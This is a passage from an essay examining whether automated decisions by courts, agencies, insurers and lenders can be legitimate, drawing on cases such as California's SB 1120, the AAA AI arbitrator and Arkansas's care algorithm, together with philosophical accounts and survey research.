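The distinction the court drew is sensible but hard to enforce, because a judge who asks the chatbot before writing his reasons can produce the same document as one who asks it afterwards. The Cartagena judge disclosed his questions, and there might have been no case if he hadn't. The Nation (2026) reports a very different approach in China, whose government claims that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year, including financial and product-liability disputes.

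California has reserved for humans a decision that private companies make. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Health plans in California already had to follow that rule, and the act extended its logic to software. According to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, an AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care by itself, and must rely on the patient's own clinical details instead of general datasets. Approvals may still be automatic.

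The legislators' reasons concerned harm to patients and had little to do with dignity. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1120* (2024), warned that without human oversight, biased training data and inscrutable inferences could do great harm in health care. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill, according to the bill's page at the California Senate. Doctors have their own interest in the rule, since insurers' refusals overrule the treatment they recommend. If software became more accurate than the insurers' reviewers, most of the stated case for the rule would disappear.

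Requiring a doctor to make the decision does not guarantee that the doctor thinks about it, and a patient gains nothing if the doctor does not. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures.

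### Arbitration by consent

Companies can choose who decides their dispute, and since November 2025 their options have included an arbitrator that is partly software. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer this "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents, according to AAA-ICDR (2025). Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, and that limiting it to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

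The software summarises each side's arguments, and the parties tell it what it has misunderstood. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, may revise and signs. An official of the association told the law firm Akin Gump that this arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". The system's name is misleading, because it provides decision support and falls well short of Volokh's robot judge. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives an expected time of 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for a typical small case. The system's value depends on whether an arbitrator given a finished draft really reconsiders the case.

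The exchange over the summary lets parties correct misunderstandings before the decision, an advantage that human judges seldom offer. Mayer Brown notes that losing parties often feel that the arbitrator did not understand their case. In April 2026 the law firm Dechert reported plans to extend the service to other types of dispute during the year. It also expected a simulator in June that would let parties see how the AI would probably decide.

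Volokh predicted that arbitration would be the testing ground for AI judges, because businesses care more about time and money than about human empathy. Two building firms arguing over an invoice give up little by agreeing to an AI arbitrator, because neither is asking for mercy or facing condemnation. Both can also afford lawyers to explain what they are accepting.

Consumers are in a weaker position. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in standard contracts, so a phone company could one day require AI arbitration in terms its customers never read. Volokh suggests that consumer groups and businesses could agree on a set of test cases and approve only a program that decides them acceptably. That would help with bias in favour of companies, which use the same arbitrators repeatedly. But customers would not have a real choice unless they could opt for a human arbitrator after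 a dispute had arisen, when they knew what they stood to lose.

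## What would make automated decisions legitimate

Most decisions about benefits, loans and jobs involve neither mercy nor blame, so the arguments for having a human decide do little to settle whether software may make them. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much of the work on the subject confuses legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as accuracy, expertise and efficiency. If they are right, an agency that proves its software accurate has still not shown that it may use the software on people. They draw on philosophers' work about the state, mainly on consent, democratic authorisation and public reason, the idea that rules need reasons which everyone subject to them could accept. Others would reply that accuracy or expertise is what gives an agency its claim to decide.

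### Better results

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes "pure instrumentalists", who judge a procedure only by how well it achieves aims such as reducing crime. He doubts that anyone holds this view without qualification. Cary Coglianese, who with David Lehr defended delegating decisions to algorithms, puts more weight on results than most others in the debate about automated decisions.

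Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that government already runs on algorithms of a kind, because officials' brains work through complex neural networks, and legislatures and agencies follow set procedures. They say critics who call software complex, inscrutable and biased should say the same of officials. Coglianese's report for ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, lists susceptibility to over-persuasion and implicit racial and gender bias among the failings of human deciders. Coglianese and Lai think an agency should decide case by case whether people or software would work better, checking that the conditions for successful machine learning exist and that the system would demonstrably improve on current practice.

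On this view, an agency may fully automate a decision once it has shown the improvement. MiDAS would have failed this test because its unreviewed fraud findings were wrong far more often than the ones staff had checked. Coglianese also thinks algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, though he warns that an automated state could lack empathy.

The claim that software is more accurate used to rest mainly on forecasting, such as predicting who will miss a court date. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results on a longer task, medical diagnosis. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose which tests to order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or the AI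 starts with a short summary and must ask a separate model for any further findings.

MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. According to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the physicians diagnosed 36% correctly when they could use textbooks and the internet and 22% when they could not. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

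People who still assume that professionals decide better than machines now have to explain why. But the cases were simulated, and the second model could reveal only what somebody had already found and written down. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes, which a hospital study in Boston is meant to examine. The physicians were generalists, although specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. Diagnosis also has a right answer that a biopsy may later confirm, unlike the decision whether to waive a debt. Solove and Matsumi call the inference from human failings to machine decisions the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people.

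Danaher objects to instrumentalism, the view that only outcomes matter, because it would let a court treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. An instrumentalist can reply that the witnesses' suffering is also an outcome. This avoids the cruel conclusion, but somebody must then decide how much suffering, secrecy or unequal treatment to accept for a gain in accuracy, and they can't work that out from accuracy figures.

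### Understanding and challenge

Danaher contrasts instrumentalists with proceduralists, who think we often cannot know the ideal outcome in advance and so judge a procedure by whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, trace this idea in law to Lon Fuller, who in 1978 defined adjudication by the affected person's role of "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments". They also cite Jeremy Waldron, who argues that law respects people by assuming they have their own view of how a rule applies to them.

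A proceduralist can accept software, even if it is slightly less accurate than officials, as long as the claimant learns the reasons and her answer can change the result. Houston's secret teacher scores would fail this test even if every score were correct. Fuller's definition seems to exclude a machine that cannot respond to reasons, but this is less of an obstacle now that language models can answer an argument in detail.

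A claimant who needs the money for rent would probably prefer a benefit office whose software explains nothing and wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims to one that gives everyone an hour's hearing and a clear letter but wrongly refuses 30%. The usual proceduralist answer, that we cannot know the right outcome independently of the procedure, works for a custody dispute but not for how much somebody earned in a fortnight, which can be checked against a payslip.

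A better answer is that somebody had to check the software's results to establish the 3% figure, and an office that tells claimants nothing loses one of the main ways of finding mistakes. But an independent auditor could do some of this checking without the claimants, so the argument supports openness more strongly than it supports a hearing for each person. Danaher himself thinks both the outcome and the procedure count.

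### Democratic control

Programmers in effect made law when they built Colorado's benefits software. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the software applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation American agencies must normally hold. The paper adds that the software ended the Medicaid coverage of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law.

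Officials could have prevented this by publishing the rules first. Danaher's worry would remain even if they had. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thought that superior knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, because a legitimate procedure needs a justification that the people subject to it can understand. Danaher argues similarly:

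1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so books may lie next to kitchenware. The workers know why the company does this, but they cannot find anything unless the software directs them. Similarly, citizens might know that a program selects likely tax evaders without knowing what makes it select someone. Danaher thinks a state that respects its citizens as equals must let them scrutinise these factors, though they need not follow every detail. He expects this to be difficult because companies and agencies keep their methods secret, machine learning produces rules that its own developers struggle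 to interpret, and new programs run on top of older ones.

Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, because an understaffed tax office can use them to recover money for public services, and they might be less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but finds each one insufficient by itself. A human reviewer may not understand the system, and if only experts can, they become a new elite. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant, but notes that the strongest chess players do not form the best teams with computers, because they tend to overrule the machine too often. An assistant might therefore teach people to defer.

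Language models now give ordinary people something close to that assistant. A claimant can have one explain a refusal letter and draft her appeal, which makes published rules easier to follow than they were when Danaher wrote. It is little help if the agency keeps secret the factors its own system uses. An agency could meet Danaher's demand with a scoring system whose weights it publishes and elected politicians can debate, but not with an opaque system that officials simply obey.

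The strongest objection to requiring that ordinary citizens can follow a procedure is that few people understand tax law either. By that standard, much of government was illegitimate before automation. Danaher replies that our dependence on experts is a compromise between good results and participation, and that we should overcome it if we can. This makes legitimacy a matter of degree. It also gives a practical test, which is whether people are less able to follow and influence a decision than they were before the agency automated it.

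Democratic approval alone does not make automated decisions legitimate. An elected parliament passed the harsh Dutch law on childcare benefits, and families still had good reason to object to it.

### Expertise

Calo and Citron ask why Congress may hand so much power to agencies, which the US Constitution barely mentions. The usual justification is that the world is too complicated for legislators, while agencies have expertise and can adapt quickly. An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up both advantages. Calo and Citron therefore think automation can undermine the case for having agencies at all, because if the software decides, Congress could just as well hire the vendor itself.

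Their main example is Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled people at home to assess how much care they needed. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The officials and the vendors had missed errors that the claimants' lawyers found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. A federal court stopped the state from using the system.

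Calo and Citron object that in Arkansas nobody knew the subject, used judgement and gave reasons. This differs from the familiar complaint about outsourcing, because a contractor's employee can do all three.

Calo and Citron concede that lawsuits reveal the worst systems, though there may be many more like them. Officials could in theory become experts in their own software and update it as conditions change, but two decades of evidence make Calo and Citron sceptical. They do not want to abolish agencies, whose turn to cheap automation they blame largely on underfunding. They would let agencies adopt technology that adds to what officials know or improves public access. Their examples are machine translation in courts, simulations of a policy's effects, and a system that helped police in Charlotte, North Carolina, identify officers at risk of misconduct.

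If a system assessed people's care needs better than nurses in every test, but nobody at the agency could explain how, claimants would get more suitable care even though the agency had, by Calo and Citron's standard, given up its expertise. Their best reply is that tests measure only past performance. If a new treatment appears or the legislature changes the rules, officials who don't understand the system won't notice that it has stopped working.

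That is a good reason to require repeated testing. Knowing how to test a system is also a form of expertise, though different from a nurse's. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an "internal law" of administrative algorithms, which might make agencies develop that expertise. But their account is less convincing for decisions that never needed expertise, such as a fixed fine for speeding.

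### Errors that fall on one group

An example shows where the four accounts diverge. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, and its officials get 10% of them wrong at random. Software would get only 5% wrong, but all its mistakes would fall on one group, a tenth of claimants, such as people whose names it fails to match with their tax records.

| Who decides | Mistakes within the group (1,000 people) | Mistakes among everyone else (9,000 people) | Total mistakes | Risk for a member of the group |
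|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Software | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| Software, with officials deciding the group's claims | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10% |

Anyone who only counts mistakes will prefer the software to the officials, because it makes half as many. They would have to prefer it even if it were wrong about every member of a group that made up a twentieth of claimants. Coglianese and Lai can avoid this conclusion by counting fairness between groups as part of what "works better", but they then need to say how much it counts.

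For a proceduralist, the choice between the officials and the software depends on what happens after a mistake. Each mistake by an official needs its own appeal, but one successful challenge to the software could lead the agency to correct all 500 mistakes. If the agency tells the group nothing, however, each member has a one in two chance of an error they cannot identify, and the officials are the better choice.

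A vote among claimants could well approve the software, because it cuts the risk for nine in ten of them from 10% to zero. The remaining tenth would keep losing, so democratic control needs protection for minorities, such as the rules on indirect discrimination. Danaher's requirement that citizens can scrutinise the factors helps that tenth more than a vote does, because they could at least find out why they lose and make their case publicly.

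Calo and Citron would presumably ask whether the agency knows about the pattern. If it does, it can choose the third row, which reduces the mistakes to 100 and leaves nobody worse off than under the officials alone. Members of the group still face a higher risk than others, but the agency could only remove that difference immediately by making other people's decisions worse. The arrangement works only if the agency can identify members of the group beforehand. That is easy when a name fails to match, but much harder if the software does badly with an ethnic minority and the agency doesn't record ethnicity. Sorting claimants by ethnicity could also be unlawful.

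### What people accept

Bambauer and Risch (2022) write in *Worse Than Human?* that few critics of algorithms have considered data on what people prefer. Chen and colleagues provide some for courts. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a short story about a man who loses his case. Depending on the version, an arbitrator denies him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court refuses him bail, or a court gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow.

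Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. The gap did not differ significantly between the camera and the prison sentence. In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.578. A hearing raised the rating by 0.287 and understandable reasoning by 0.295, whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. Together these gains roughly equal the gap, so people rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

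Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Doubts about its accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, the feeling that it did not understand John's perspective for 12%, and the lack of a chance for him to voice his arguments for only 2%. These shares depend on a strong statistical assumption that the experiment could not test. If they are roughly right, reliable evidence of accuracy would improve an algorithm's reputation more than a sympathetic manner would.

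Later research also finds that people prefer human decision-makers. In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,822 participants, who recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster but trusted a human judge more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the type of case made little difference. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. However, 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse.

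In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) treat a preference for human decision-makers as algorithm aversion when algorithms generally do better. The aversion is not always a mistake, because an applicant may accept that software is consistent and still want to talk to somebody who can make an exception for her.

Public acceptance matters in practice because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, but it does not justify a procedure. Chen and colleagues told their participants that the algorithm was highly accurate, and a vendor could tell the public the same about an inaccurate system. Their participants also gave higher ratings when John had a hearing, even though he still lost. An agency could improve its ratings by adding a hearing that never changes a decision.

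People's dislike of an automated system is also a poor guide to its legitimacy. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may prefer profiling by human officials because they can rely on the officials' bias in their favour. If so, their dissatisfaction with a fairer program would not be an argument against it.

### Private companies with market power

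Most of these theories are about the state, which can force people to obey. A company's simplest claim to legitimacy is consent. An applicant who dislikes a bank's software can go to another bank, and if enough people leave, the bank has a reason to change.

Consent means little when a person has no alternative or never chose the company. OQ, whom a lender refused because of her SCHUFA score, could choose her lender but not the company that scored her. Uber's drivers agreed to its terms, but a driver who earns his living through one dominant app cannot easily refuse them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers often govern their workers without being accountable to them. The democratic account then applies to a company for the same reason it applies to a state, because the company makes rules for people who have no say in them and cannot easily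 leave.

Results also look different from the applicant's side. Suppose a lender earns €400 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €4,000 on one that the customer doesn't. Lending is profitable on average only if the chance of default is below about 9%. If the lender's software correctly identifies a group with a 10% risk, the lender refuses them all, although nine in ten would have repaid. The software has made no error by the lender's standards. In a competitive market, a lender with lower costs or higher interest rates might accept these applicants. If one lender dominates, or if every lender relies on the same score, these applicants may not get a loan anywhere.

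When employers share software, its mistakes can also shut the same people out of many jobs. Suppose five employers each use a program that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the five programs make their mistakes independently, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If the employers all use the same program with the same settings, all five will reject one in five. No single employer's hiring has become less accurate, so none has a reason to change supplier. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions of this kind become a serious moral concern when they shut people out of a broad range of opportunities. Workday says its customers use its tools in different ways, which would reduce the effect.

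Unlike an agency on Calo and Citron's account, a company does not need expertise to justify its existence, and it may run its business badly at its own expense. That freedom is harder to defend when the company's mistakes mainly harm people who can't avoid it. Customers who cannot leave need what citizens need from an agency, such as reasons for decisions and a way to have mistakes corrected.

Competition law could restore some of the choice that makes consent meaningful. In *Antitrust by Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai expect digital technology to give firms subtler ways to restrict competition, so antitrust authorities will increasingly need machine learning to detect them. But more competition between lenders would not help an applicant like OQ if every lender bought its scores from the same agency.
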